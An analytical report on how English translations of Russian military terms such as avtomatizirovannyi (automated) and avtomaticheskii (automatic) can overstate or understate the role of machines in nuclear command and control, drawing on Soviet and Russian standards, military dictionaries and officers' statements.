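# Automated and Automatic: How Translation Distorts Russian and Chinese Sources on Nuclear Command

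## The steps of nuclear command and the words for machine involvement

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send and carry out the orders. Computers have been part of this work since the 1950s, and governments have begun to make promises about limiting their role. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, found no similar statement from Russia, although Russian experts agree that human judgment should remain central. She also notes that outsiders cannot easily verify such promises. Outsiders depend heavily on what Russian and Chinese officers, officials and engineers write, and many read it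 in English.

Russian military writers use *avtomatizirovannyi* for systems in which people and machines share the work and *avtomaticheskii* for systems that run without people. Chinese writers have their own terms for computerized command, AI in warfare and a counterstrike launched on warning. Translators often render several of these terms as "automated", which English speakers use both for a display that an officer reads and for a machine that operates without one. Readers who have only the English may therefore credit machines with more or less authority over nuclear weapons than the Russian or Chinese author did.

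### From detection to launch

A response to a nuclear attack has five steps: detection, assessment, decision, transmission of the order, and launch. Official American lists divide the work somewhat differently. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey 2019) lists four functions: detecting and characterizing the attack, bringing the President and senior advisers into conference, sending out the authenticated decision, and keeping control of the surviving forces. The Pentagon's list of five, reproduced in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy 2026), also includes planning and the training and upkeep of forces, most of which happens in peacetime. The five steps used here cover only what must happen between an enemy launch and a response. The details below are American because the United States has published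 the most. Other nuclear states organize the work differently, but any state that intends to respond to an attack must carry out the same steps in some form.

Machines do most of the detection. Satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars track it later in its flight. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), the system generates an alert by itself when the data exceed a preset threshold. Beforehand, people choose the threshold and require that two independent kinds of sensor, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, detect the threat. American officials call this requirement "dual phenomenology" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

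Assessment means finding out whether the alert is real and, if it is, how large the attack is and where it will land. Computers calculate each missile's path, point of impact and remaining flight time, and compare the satellite data with the radar tracks. Senior officials in a command center then review the result and check it against further sources before the next step. One error they guard against is a false alarm, which indicates an attack when there is none. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) lists a malfunctioning early-warning system among the things that could start a nuclear war through misperception or miscalculation.

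In the United States, only the President can decide to use nuclear weapons. Under the Department of Defense's published account, the President would hear a briefing on what nuclear weapons could achieve and on the legal and diplomatic consequences, take advice from the secretary of defense and military commanders, and perhaps consult allies. Machines' role at this step is decision support, meaning software that gathers the incoming data, lays out possible responses with their likely results, and leaves the choice to a person. Commanders want it because an intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, which leaves them little time. A state may also launch on warning, which means launching its nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands. That term describes when the launch happens and doesn't specify who or what decides. The same is true of the Chinese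 term *yujing fanji*, early-warning counterstrike.

Once the President has decided, pre-programmed equipment composes an emergency action message, the encrypted order to the forces. The message goes out by landline, satellite, aircraft and very-low-frequency transmitters, which can reach submerged submarines. Very few people may be involved in sending it. From the 1960s the United States had a rocket that could broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them. The Soviet Union built its own reserve system for sending launch orders, Perimeter, which Western writers call Dead Hand.

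Crews launch the missiles, and under the two-person rule two people must agree and act at the same moment. Their part ends when the missile leaves. Saltini lists missile guidance and logistical planning for launch orders among the Cold War uses of rule-based AI (programs that follow rules written in advance).

Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decision. The policy still allows sensors to raise alerts and message equipment to encode orders automatically. Several steps in a chain of command can therefore be automatic while a person still makes the decision. Describing a country's nuclear command as automatic or not automatic tells readers little unless it is clear which step is meant.

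### Four English words

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the ISO/IEC international standard vocabulary for the field, defines "automatic", "automation" and "automated" in a single entry, as describing a process or system that, under specified conditions, "functions without human intervention". According to a note to the entry, the committee took the definition from a 2015 ISO/IEC vocabulary and added "automated" and "automation" as headwords. The standard therefore doesn't help a translator distinguish *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated) from *avtomaticheskii* (automatic), because it gives both English words the meaning of *avtomaticheskii*.

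ISO/IEC define "autonomous" much more strictly. An autonomous system can change its own goal, or the use its makers intended for it, without outside intervention, control or oversight. A machine built to fire missiles whenever certain sensors trip would therefore be automatic but far from autonomous, since it could do only what its builders laid down. Few people use the word this strictly. Cortino and Murphy use "autonomous" for command systems that execute operations without human input, which is nearly what ISO/IEC mean by "automatic". The European Union's machinery rules, cited alongside the ISO/IEC entry in bidt's *autonomous systems*, require only that a mobile machine work safely without an operator's permanent involvement. BSI (2024), a draft British vocabulary for aviation, treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction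 to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, record another usage, in which the three words rank machines by complexity: a tripwire is "automatic", a programmable thermostat "automated", and a robot that teaches itself to walk "autonomous". On that scale an "automated" machine is more complex than an "automatic" one, whatever the human role.

An AI-enabled system uses AI for some part of its work. ISO/IEC define an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, and they add that such systems operate with "varying levels of automation". A reader therefore learns almost nothing from the label about how much authority a system has, and little about its technique. "AI-enabled early warning", for example, could describe either of two kinds of AI that Saltini distinguishes. The rule-based programs of the Cold War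 do well on predictable inputs and badly outside their rules, while in deep learning a model extracts patterns from data and may produce confident errors that nobody can trace.

ANSI's *Dictionary for Information Systems* (1990), which the US government adopted as a reference, defines "automate" as converting something to automatic operation, and "automatic" as working without intervention by a human operator. By that standard, "automated" would mean that no people are involved, but ordinary and official usage are both looser. Even the same dictionary has an entry for "automatic programming", in which a computer performs only "some stages of the work" of preparing a program. In the standard *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, emergency braking performs "automated functions" but does not count as driving automation, because it intervenes only momentarily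 and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A US Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons, which CNAS (2023) published with commentary, covers munitions capable of "automated target selection", in which the weapon selects the target.

Saltini and colleagues describe decision-support tools that "automate certain information processing functions without removing humans from decision-making authority", including "automated" threat assessment and "automated" reporting of which forces are ready. A few pages later, in a table of measures that make sure weapons will fire when ordered, they list a "fully automated launch system". Both uses of "automated" are normal English. The word "fully" distinguishes them, but a headline writer or a hurried translator can easily drop it.

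English could mark the difference with the prefix "semi-". The American air-defense network of the 1950s, which linked warning radars to the centers that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, was called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, with "semi-" indicating that people still did part of the job. But writers never made a general habit of using the prefix, so this report needs a convention. From this point, "automated" outside quotation marks means done by people and machines together, as *avtomatizirovannyi* does. "Automatic" means done by a machine without human action once someone has started it or its conditions are met, and "autonomous" means able to choose among actions without human direction. This use of "automated" deliberately departs from ISO/IEC because the standard has no word for the sense that Russian writers use most.

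### One phrase at five steps

Suppose a newspaper reports that Norland, an invented country, has put an "automated nuclear control system" into service. The phrase could describe any of these five machines.

| Step | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sounds an alarm in a bunker when satellite data pass a threshold | Judge the alarm and do everything after it |
| Assessment | Counts the incoming missiles, predicts where they will land and rates its own confidence | A general accepts or rejects the estimate |
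| Decision | Shows the president three prepared responses and the minutes remaining | The president picks one, or none |
| Transmission | Encodes the president's order and sends it to every base over four channels | The president decides; no clerk or relay officer handles the order |
| Launch | Checks the order's code and fires from a silo with nobody in it | The president decides; no crew is there to question the order |

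The president of Norland decides in every case, but the human role shrinks a good deal down the table. In the alarm case, dozens of people still stand between the machine and a nuclear war. In the empty silo case there is one person, and if someone forges the code there may be none.

The decision aid could be altered so that, if the count of incoming warheads passes one hundred and the president has not answered within five minutes, the computer chooses a response and sends the order itself. The newspaper's report would fit this version equally well, but Scharre and Horowitz's terms distinguish the two. In the original version the president is "in the loop", because the machine stops and waits for a person. If the computer proceeds alone but the president can still cancel, the president is "on the loop"; if nobody can cancel, people are "out of the loop". Scharre and Horowitz also insist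 that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A land mine and a toaster both work by a simple switch with no human involved once they are set, but the mine is far more dangerous. Similarly, the alarm in Norland's bunker and the altered decision aid are both automatic, but only the decision aid can start a war.

### Two directions of error

Readers can misread such a phrase in two ways. They can exaggerate the machine's role, concluding that a computer holds launch authority when the source describes a screen that helps a commander. They can also understate it, picturing officers at consoles when the source describes an order that goes out with no one handling it. Exaggeration can make a rival look reckless, and Saltini counts misunderstanding of other countries' intentions about human control among the possible sources of grave consequences. Understatement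 attracts less attention, but it may be the worse mistake to make about a real system because it hides a step where no person would catch a fault.

Flattening, or translating two source terms with one English word, can produce either error, depending partly on the reader. If *avtomatizirovannyi* is translated as "automated", a reader who understands that word as ISO/IEC do will wrongly conclude that no officers are involved. If *avtomaticheskii* is also translated as "automated", a reader used to "automated" payroll and "automated" check-in desks with staff beside them will assume the involvement of officers who were not in the text. An exact adjective removes this source of confusion, but the reader still needs to know which step it describes. A Russian author who calls a system automatic may mean only that it sends a message a person has already approved.

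## Official Russian definitions of automated and automatic

Soviet engineers' written definitions distinguish *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated) from *avtomaticheskii* (automatic) by whether people take part. The main text is *ГОСТ 34.003-90* (GOST 34.003-90), the state standard of terms for automated systems. L. M. Zaidenberg, Yu. B. Irz and colleagues drafted it for a Soviet ministry. The state standards committee approved it in December 1990, and it took effect on 1 January 1992, a few days after the Soviet Union dissolved. Its terms were mandatory in documentation for automated systems under the state standardization program, but only recommended in scientific and teaching literature.

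### People inside the system

The standard defines an *avtomatizirovannaya sistema* (automated system) as "sistema, sostoyashchaya iz personala i kompleksa sredstv avtomatizatsii ego deyatel'nosti", a system consisting of personnel and a set of means for automating their work. The equipment alone is the *kompleks sredstv avtomatizatsii*, which covers every component of the system "za isklyucheniem lyudei", except people. A Russian engineer following the standard would count the duty crew as part of a missile force's new "system" and use the longer term for the cabinets, cables and software, which are probably what English speakers picture when they read about the system.

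An appendix explains "automated" and "automatic" as they apply to processes. An automated process takes place "pri sovmestnom uchastii cheloveka i sredstv avtomatizatsii" (with the joint participation of a person and means of automation), while an automatic process takes place "bez uchastiya cheloveka" (without the participation of a person). The drafters marked the appendix as reference material, so it is not binding, but the definition that includes personnel is in the binding part of the document.

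The Russian standard gives English equivalents for most of its terms, and it translates *avtomatizirovannaya sistema* as "automated system". A translator who follows it will therefore use a word to which ISO/IEC give the opposite meaning. The English equivalents are not very reliable anyway. For example, the one for data on an object's current state is "AS rapid information". A better one is CAD, or computer-aided design, for *sistema avtomatizirovannogo proektirovaniya*, literally "system of automated design". Because people design with CAD software, "computer-aided" conveys the joint work that *avtomatizirovannyi* implies, and translators of military texts could use it too.

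The 1990 Soviet vocabulary, GOST 34.003, remained in use after the Soviet Union dissolved. *ГОСТ Р 59792-2021* (2021), a Russian standard on testing automated systems, takes its terms and definitions from it. *ГОСТ Р 71765-2024* (2024), on the control of industrial processes, took effect in November 2024, and its official English title still contains "automated control systems". Neither document shows whether a newer vocabulary has reworded the 1990 definition. The 1990 wording is the right reference for Russian texts from the 1990s and 2000s, but a translator working on a more recent text should check which vocabulary applies.

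### Automated control beside automatic control

The 1990 standard defines automated systems, automated processes and automatic processes. For automated and automatic control, the clearest source is *Теория управления* (Control Theory), a dictionary from the Institute of Control Sciences of the Russian Academy of Sciences. In it, Агаев, Алескеров and colleagues (2024) define 1,047 terms. They checked their selection by searching about 17,000 publications that the institute's staff and their co-authors produced between 2004 and 2023. The dictionary's terms made up more than 80 percent of all occurrences of scientific terms in those publications. The dictionary is therefore a fair record of how Russian control engineers write, at least at this institute.

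The entry for automated control (*avtomatizirovannoe upravlenie*) describes control in which a person is present in the control loop ("v konture upravleniya prisutstvuet chelovek"). This person keeps certain functions, which may be the most general ones, such as setting goals and checking results, or those that resist automation. The entry for an automated control system (*avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya*, or ASU) leaves people the same functions and calls the system "organizational and technical".

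In automatic control (*avtomaticheskoe upravlenie*), both the controlling part and the controlled part are technical or "cybernetic" objects. No person is in the loop, and the control actions take effect automatically. A household thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a setting and switches the boiler on or off, and people act only to change the setting.

Translating *v konture* as "in the loop", as translators will be tempted to do, can imply more human authority than the Russian does. In Scharre and Horowitz's usage, "human in the loop" describes a machine that stops and waits for a person. The Russian condition is much weaker, because somebody who sets the goals or checks the results can satisfy it. For example, Norland's altered decision aid can send the order without the president. If he can still cancel the order, he keeps a checking function in the Russian dictionary's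 terms, so on a literal reading the arrangement is still automated control. If nobody can cancel it, the answer depends on whether setting a machine's goal beforehand counts as being present in the loop, which the entry leaves open.

### Two military dictionaries

The USSR Ministry of Defense's *Dictionary of Basic Military Terms* (1965) is older than the civilian definitions and closer to the subject. The faculty of the General Staff Academy compiled its approximately 1,600 entries for officers of all ranks, and the Soviet military publisher printed 27,000 copies. A Canadian government translation bureau later produced an English version for a US Air Force series on Soviet military thought.

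One entry describes the *avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya voiskami*, which the translators call an "automated troop command and control system". Computers and other equipment collect, process, store and output information and perform calculations for planning operations. According to the entry, this makes the work of commands and staffs more effective, which places the machines in a supporting role. The preceding entry uses the same Russian adjective for a navigation system, but the translators wrote "automatic navigational system". The equipment finds the position of an aircraft or ship automatically, and the crew can then steer by hand or leave steering to the machine. The Russian author chose the adjective that allows for the crew's involvement, so "automatic" exaggerates the machine's role, though the mistake is understandable because much of the work is automatic.

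The entry for an automated radio system fits neither of the 1990 definitions. The system's basic processes run "without human intervention, but under human control", so nobody takes part in the work, yet somebody remains responsible for it. The English also doesn't show which Russian noun was translated as "control". *Upravlenie* would mean that a person directs the equipment, whereas *kontrol'*, a false friend, means checking or monitoring. In the Institute of Control Sciences dictionary, for example, *avtomaticheskii kontrol' orfografii i punktuatsii* is a spell checker. A statement that a weapon is under human *kontrol'* may likewise mean only that somebody monitors it.

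NATO and Russia later compiled a joint glossary in Russian, English and French. Its Russian entry defines an automated troop control system as an "elektronnaya sistema" (electronic system) that collects and processes information, displays the situation, calculates how to divide resources among forces, prepares data for decisions and simulates operations. The entry does not list personnel as part of the system and mentions people only as the command bodies whose functions the equipment supports. It therefore describes roughly what the 1990 standard calls the means of automation. An official Russian text can thus use *avtomatizirovannaya sistema* for the equipment alone.

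The English version is headed "automated command and control system". The French heading, "système d'information et de commandement" (information and command system), omits "automated", so French readers are unlikely to imagine a computer giving orders. The NATO index lists the automated system only as a Russian term. NATO's own list has a "command and control information system", which sounds like much the same equipment, but the name doesn't suggest that a computer gives orders.

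### Upravlenie and boevoe upravlenie

The noun *upravlenie* is at least as hard to translate as the adjectives. *ГОСТ 34.003-90* defines it as a set of purposeful actions that includes assessing the situation and the state of the controlled object, choosing what to do to it, and doing it. In a nuclear attack, those actions would include assessing the attack, deciding how to respond, and launching. English has no everyday noun that covers all of this, so translators choose among several that each cover part of it.

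In the opening pages of the NATO glossary, *upravlenie* appears as "steering" for a submarine's rudder, "control" for its buoyancy, "management" for personnel, and "command and control" for equipment that supports a missile system. The translation also varies in the USSR Ministry of Defense dictionary, where *upravlenie voiskami* (literally, control of troops) is "troop command and control" in one entry and "control" in the next, on air defense troops. NATO and Russia agreed on common definitions for "prisoner of war" and "high seas", but the NATO glossary's index lists separate NATO and Russian entries for "command and control".

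In English, "control" can suggest a valve or a regulator, "command" suggests an officer with authority, and "management" suggests office work. The Russian noun has none of these associations and leaves open who assesses and chooses. The adjective, "automated" or "automatic", specifies this only for the system as a whole.

*Boevoe upravlenie* is narrower. *Boevoi* comes from *boi*, battle, and Russian soldiers use it for many things connected with real operations, including alert duty (*boevoe dezhurstvo*). In writing about nuclear forces, *boevoe upravlenie* means passing orders to the forces and supervising their execution. In the sequence of five steps, it covers transmission and the oversight of launch, but not the earlier decision to use nuclear weapons. The usual English translation, "combat control", conveys neither the nuclear context nor the limit to passing and supervising orders.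 "Battle management" conveys them even less well and suggests a commander choosing targets during a fight.

### Avtonomnyi

Russian military writers use *avtonomnyi* for several kinds of independence, most of which do not involve machines making choices. In the USSR Ministry of Defense dictionary, *avtonomnoe upravlenie* of air defense means decentralized control, with separate command posts directing their own weapons. A submarine's *avtonomnost'* is its endurance, the number of days it can stay at sea without resupply. *Avtonomnye* radio-navigation aids are those that work without shore stations.

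The navigation sense is still in use. Агаев and colleagues define autonomous navigation as navigation without outside information. They also define an autonomous system as one able to perform tasks or make decisions without human intervention, which is close to the ordinary English meaning. In *ГОСТ 34.003-90* the adverb *avtonomno* describes local devices in an industrial plant that perform a control function on their own. The term for them in the English column is "local automatic system".

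A Russian author who describes an *avtonomnyi* command post may mean a bunker with its own generators, water and food, where a crew can work for weeks after losing contact with the outside. An English reader who sees "autonomous command post" may instead picture a bunker with nobody in it. "Self-contained" is the better translation when the passage is about supplies, power or communications, and "autonomous" is right when it describes a machine selecting its own actions. If the context doesn't show which meaning is intended, the adjective should stay in Russian, with a note.

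### ASBU, word by word

The system that carries orders to Russian nuclear forces is called *Avtomatizirovannaya sistema boevogo upravleniya* (ASBU). Each of the four words can be mistranslated into English.

The feminine ending of *avtomatizirovannaya* ties it to *sistema*, and *boevogo upravleniya* ("of combat control") is in the genitive, so the phrase describes an automated system for combat control, not automated combat control. Russian could express the second meaning with a different ending, as in its term for computer-aided design, where the adjective modifies "design". English adjectives have no such endings, so "automated combat control system" allows both readings. The difference is small until a headline writer shortens the phrase to "automated combat control", which goes beyond the Russian meaning.

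The A in ASBU stands for *avtomatizirovannaya* ("automated"), but *avtomaticheskaya* ("automatic") begins with the same letter, so a reader who sees only the abbreviation may expand it as "automatic". Russian engineers generally avoid this confusion among themselves because they abbreviate *sistema avtomaticheskogo upravleniya*, an automatic control system, as SAU, with the S first.

*Sistema* includes the crews if the author follows the 1990 standard, but it may mean only the equipment if the author follows the joint glossary. *Boevogo* means to a Russian specialist that the orders are operational, but it doesn't mean "nuclear", which a translator has to infer from the context. *Upravleniya* is the noun with the widest range of meaning, but *boevogo* narrows it here to passing and supervising orders.

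| English rendering | What it is likely to make a reader believe |
|---|---|
| Automated combat control system | Either that officers work with computers or, for a reader who follows ISO/IEC, that no officers are involved |
| Automatic combat control system | A machine sends out the orders, or even directs the fighting, with no people |
| Autonomous combat control system | A machine chooses what to order |
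| Automated battle management system | Software helps commanders in an ordinary battle; nothing suggests nuclear weapons |
| Automated combat command and control system | Computers share in the decision as well as in passing it on |
| Automated nuclear command system | The right weapons, but a computer seems to hold the authority |
| Computer-aided system for passing orders to nuclear forces | People pass on the orders with the help of machines |

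The last rendering is the closest in meaning, though it adds "nuclear" and "passing orders," which the Russian leaves implicit. It is too long to repeat, so a translator can give it once and write ASBU afterward. "Automatic" and "autonomous" are wrong, and both exaggerate the machine's role. "Battle management" understates the stakes, since a reader might not realize that the text concerns nuclear orders.

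### How much a definition proves

If a Russian manual that strictly follows the 1990 standard calls the ASBU automated, a reader can conclude that the system has personnel, but not that anyone handles the order after the president gives it. The term would apply equally to a system with a clerk at every relay and to one in which a single officer entered the order at headquarters and equipment then encoded it, relayed it and fired the missile from an unmanned silo.

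The standard defines a task of an automated system as a formalized set of *avtomaticheskikh* (automatic) actions, so automated systems perform automatic actions by definition. Госстандарт СССР's *Автоматизированные системы. Основные положения* (1989) (Automated Systems: Basic Provisions), guidance from the Soviet standards committee, is more explicit. It counts specialists among the system's components but states that the system's functions run in either automated (interactive) or automatic mode. A Russian article saying that an automated system sends orders automatically therefore does not contradict itself, and a translator who changes one word to match the other introduces an error.

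Machines in an automated system can have the authority to choose and carry out actions. For industrial processes, the 1990 standard includes two functions in the same kind of automated system: an information function, which gathers and processes data and passes it to staff or to other systems, and a control function, which evaluates the data, selects an action and carries it out. In a chemical plant, the first might show a pressure reading to an operator while the second opens a valve. The plant's control system would be called *avtomatizirovannaya* in either case. The standard's only entry on military control systems covers their ability to keep working under attack and interference, not how they divide work between people and machines.

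The USSR Ministry of Defense dictionary uses both adjectives for military communications, a field close to nuclear command. Its entry on *avtomatizirovannye* (automated) channels describes radio relays in which main stations, 200 to 500 kilometers apart, monitor and switch the unstaffed stations between them. The dictionary also describes *avtomaticheskaya* (automatic) telegraphy, which passes telegrams through every station without telegraphists. The difference in adjectives makes some sense, because people at the main stations can intervene in the radio network. But in both networks messages cross the intermediate stations with nobody handling them, so "automated" in the Russian sense does not guarantee that a person is present at each point along the way.

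Russian writers also depart from the definitions. The 1965 dictionary was compiled to reduce a "marked lack of coordination in terminology" in Soviet military writing, which suggests that officers were using such words inconsistently. The 1990 standard is binding only for documentation, so a general can ignore it in an interview. Агаев and colleagues include people in their general entry on automated control systems, but they define two narrower kinds, for production and for industrial processes, as collections of hardware and software. A specialist would know that these systems also have human operators, but a translator relying on such an entry could reasonably conclude that they have none.

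When a careful Russian author uses *avtomaticheskii* for a particular function, such as relaying a message, it is good evidence that no person takes part in that function, although someone may have switched the equipment on. *Avtomatizirovannyi*, applied to a whole system, is good evidence that people take part somewhere in it, but almost no evidence about any single step, such as whether an officer could stop a launch order.

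## Russian officers and military theorists on automation and AI

Officers giving interviews do not have to follow the 1990 Soviet standard. An officer who calls a system *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated) may have chosen the word carefully or may just be repeating the equipment's name. If he adds that the system is not *avtomaticheskii* (automatic), he must have the difference in mind. Sergei Karakaev, who took command of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces in 2010, for example, reportedly called the system that delivers combat orders to his forces automated but not automatic.

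### Karakaev's distinction

Oleg Shakirov reports the remark in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), one of four surveys the European Leadership Network commissioned on how Chinese, French, Russian and British specialists write about AI in nuclear decision-making. He relied mainly on Russian military journals in covering early warning and nuclear command, and added some remarks by officers and officials.

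A study note on Knowt, a note-sharing site, summarizes the paper and explains "automated" as "requiring human input" and "automatic" as "self-executing". These explanations may be Shakirov's or the note-taker's, and nothing shows that Karakaev used them. The note-taker doesn't identify the interview or give its date, but Karakaev must have spoken before the paper came out in November 2023. He presumably used the Russian words *avtomatizirovannaya* and *avtomaticheskaya*, since no other pair fits the contrast as well.

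The remark covers only the delivery of orders, which is part of *boevoe upravlenie* (combat control), so it does not show who or what decides. It also does not show how many people handle an order during delivery, or where. Karakaev also rejected the idea that advances in AI would lead the missile forces to give up duty shifts, the crews who take turns keeping watch. That suggests people are involved at the receiving end, although a shift could be there mainly to look after the equipment.

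Some officers use *avtomatizirovannyi* for systems that need very little human action. Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel, told News.ru (2026) that the automated control system at an air-defense brigade's command post "mozhet vse za tebya reshit'" (can decide everything for you). He said the commander did not need to step in, though he could always reassign a target to another weapon or cancel the firing. In Scharre and Horowitz's terms, this commander is on the loop rather than in it. If Karakaev used the word as broadly as Khodarenok did, an order could reach the launchers without any action by officers, who would only have the chance to stop it. The phrase "requiring human input" rules out that reading, but it may not be Karakaev's.

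In English the remark nearly contradicts itself, because ISO/IEC give "automated" and "automatic" the same meaning. A translator who normally uses "automated" for both Russian words would have to write "automated but not automated", and would at least notice the problem. Ryabikhin (2019) evidently anticipated it, because when he described the Russian combat control system in English in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, he put "computer aided" in brackets after "automated".

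### The fourth-generation systems in English

Most news reports use only one of the adjectives "automated" and "automatic", so readers have no contrast to clarify its meaning. In 2011 Karakaev told the newspaper *Izvestia* that his forces were introducing a fourth generation of control equipment. DefenceTalk's *Strategic Missile Forces Upgrade Command and Control Systems* calls the equipment "automated control systems", each with triple-redundant communications, and describes it as based on "digital alert transmission systems". "Control" could refer to control of a missile, a regiment or the decision to fire. "Alert transmission" is also misleading, since English readers will probably think of a warning that enemy missiles are on their way, which would make the system part of detection. But Karakaev was talking about the links between commanders and launchers, which he said mattered more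 as the launch systems aged, so the "alerts" are probably orders.

SatNews' *Russia—New Command System To Be In Place By 2016 (Comms)* (2013) relayed a later Defense Ministry announcement from RIA Novosti. This time the phrase is "automated command and control system", but the description of what the system does matters more than the choice of adjective. It sends orders in digital form "bypassing intermediary levels straight to the launch pad" and allows quick targeting and retargeting of missiles.

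In May 2015 Colonel Igor Yegorov, a ministry press officer for the missile forces, described the fourth-generation system again, in connection with the Yars mobile missile. Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015) has no word for automation in its headline or its quotation from him. "Combat management" almost certainly translates *boevoe upravlenie*. Yegorov said that the system would make orders more likely to get through and let them travel farther.

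A translator could also have written "automatic", as the Canadian bureau mistakenly did for a navigation system in the 1965 Soviet dictionary. The table includes that version for comparison.

| English wording | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| "Automated control systems" (DefenceTalk) | Computers help officers run the missile forces or, on ISO/IEC's definition, run them without officers |
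| "Automatic control systems" (a one-word slip) | A machine controls the missiles and may be able to launch them |
| "Automated command and control system" (SatNews) | Computers take part in deciding as well as in sending orders |
| "Combat management system" (Interfax) | Software helps officers run an ordinary battle |

The reports describe equipment for transmitting orders. If orders bypass the intermediate levels, presumably the headquarters between Moscow and the launchers, then staff there no longer have to pass them on. Readers who take "automated" to mean that officers still relay each order will understate the machine's role at that step. Readers of the "automatic" version will exaggerate it, since nothing in the reports suggests that a computer originates orders or that no crew receives them. The reports also leave unclear whether the equipment chooses new targets or only transmits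 a person's choice.

Fewer relays mean fewer places where a valid order can get lost, but also fewer places where somebody might question a false one. Russian spokesmen mention only the first effect. A commander who wants to deter an attack has reason to advertise that his orders will arrive, for example by citing triple redundancy. When he speaks to people afraid of accidental war, he has reason to stress that the system isn't automatic. The two claims are compatible, but each leaves out what the other audience would want to know.

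### What early-warning officials leave to people

Sergei Suchkov, head of Russia's Main Center for Missile Attack Warning, described the division of labor between equipment and personnel more concretely, using the example of a North Korean missile that his equipment detected in March 2022. In the English of Shakirov's paper, radars and command posts established that a launch had occurred, but personnel made "the final decision on the validity of the launch" after analyzing the missile's parameters.

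The word "launch" could mislead readers here. The missile was North Korean, and Suchkov's crews were deciding whether the detection was genuine. If an editor cut "the validity of", the sentence would have Russian radar operators making the final decision on a launch, which sounds like authority to fire. The note-taker on Knowt comes close to this misreading by writing that personnel "validated the launch".

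Suchkov's account fits the Soviet standards well, since the equipment performs automatic functions inside a system that includes people. It is also better evidence than a general assurance, because he describes a particular occasion. But his crews were watching a single missile from a country that was not attacking Russia. They may have had time for a comprehensive analysis that they would not have with hundreds of warheads minutes away. The story also reflects well on his staff.

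Shakirov's sources describe a similar arrangement at the Don-2N radar near Moscow. The radar can track more than a hundred complex ballistic targets automatically, but an operator has to press a button before interceptor missiles launch.

Yury Anoshko, who runs the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, would use AI for mathematical work and for diagnosing faults in the radar stations. He would leave decisions based on warning data to people because a software error could have irreversible consequences, and he cited the film *Terminator* as a warning. Anoshko presumably knows the equipment well, but his "must" is a recommendation, so it is weaker evidence of current practice than Suchkov's account of an actual detection.

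Other Russian authors want machines to do more of the assessment. Lieutenant Colonel Andrei Zhuravlev argues that people cannot effectively process the volume of radar imagery they now receive and proposes using neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst of strategic weapons, suggests that AI should estimate the scale and source of an attack and the attacker's possible intentions, and help develop responses. Under such a system an officer would still confirm the warning, as Suchkov requires, but he would be judging information that software had assembled and interpreted. Officials could still truthfully say that people make the final decision, even as those people became less able to disagree with the machine.

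### Automation and intellectualization

Zhuravlev's proposal goes beyond what Russian theorists call *avtomatizatsiya* (automation). Automation in the older sense means giving machines procedures that people have already worked out. Russian theorists use a separate word, *intellektualizatsiya* (intellectualization), for adding AI methods such as machine learning to a system. Chinese writers have a comparable term, *zhinenghua*.

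Two proposals for the missile forces in Shakirov's survey show the difference between automation and intellectualization. The first, made in 2015 at the Peter the Great academy, which trains missile officers, was a mathematical model for automating the logistics of mobile missile units. It was meant to shorten the management cycle by a factor of 1.9 and information processing time by a factor of 2.8, and to double the likelihood that orders would get through under nuclear or electronic attack. The second, from 2018, used a neural network to predict how much longer components of missile systems would keep working, and its developers first tried it on air-conditioning equipment. Neither proposal is evidence of what the forces have in service. The 2015 figures are goals, and a test on air-conditioning equipment does not show that AI has a role in launch orders.

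Intellectualization refers to the use of AI techniques, whereas *avtomatizirovannyi* and *avtomaticheskii* refer to whether people take part in a system's operation, so neither property implies the other. The alarm in Norland's bunker is automatic and contains no AI. The neural network for spare parts contains AI, but it can give an engineer a date and leave the repair to him. The distinction also applies to the missile forces' guard equipment. The remote-controlled Dym-2 complex, which protects launch sites for the Yars and Avangard missiles, can work under human control or autonomously. Developers want future turrets at Sarmat sites to recognize people and objects with neural networks. A Russian article about AI in the missile forces may therefore be about perimeter security. Matvienko and Uvarov listed eight classes of tasks for AI in these forces in 2021, and only one was decision support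 for combat control and daily management. The others included network traffic, biometric identification and patrol routes.

Vasily Burenok complains that Russian writers blur the distinction between automation and AI. He is president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and heads the 46th Central Research Institute, which the Defense Ministry made its lead organization for military AI in 2021. According to a NATO Defense College review of his work, he objects to a "fashionable tendency" in Russian media and military writing to describe as AI any system with automated command elements, or any object that runs on "uncomplicated algorithms". Burenok may have an institutional interest in reserving the label for the kind of work his institute leads, and he thinks genuine AI could change the nature of armed struggle. Even so, the loose usage he describes is a problem for anyone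 who reads Russian sources in translation. If a Russian author calls a simple program *iskusstvennyi intellekt*, a translator can correctly write "artificial intelligence" and still mislead the English reader.

Even descriptions of real machine learning can exaggerate its authority. Lieutenant Colonel Aleksandr Ivashov, an engineer at a Defense Ministry institute, told an interviewer that a new military neural network "prinimaet resheniya" (makes decisions), Vesti.ru reported. He then explained that the program uses radar data to identify the type of an incoming drone and suggests how best to hit it, so the "decision" is a classification and a recommendation.

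The word *reshenie* is also easy to mistranslate because it means both "decision" and "solution". Deputy defense minister Dmitry Shcherbinin told Kommersant that the ministry was introducing AI to analyze the situation and support the command of troops, and that "chast' reshenii nakhoditsya v boevoi aprobatsii" (some of the solutions are in combat trials), by which he meant products. Translating *reshenii* as "decisions" would wrongly suggest that the Russian army was testing a machine's decisions in combat.

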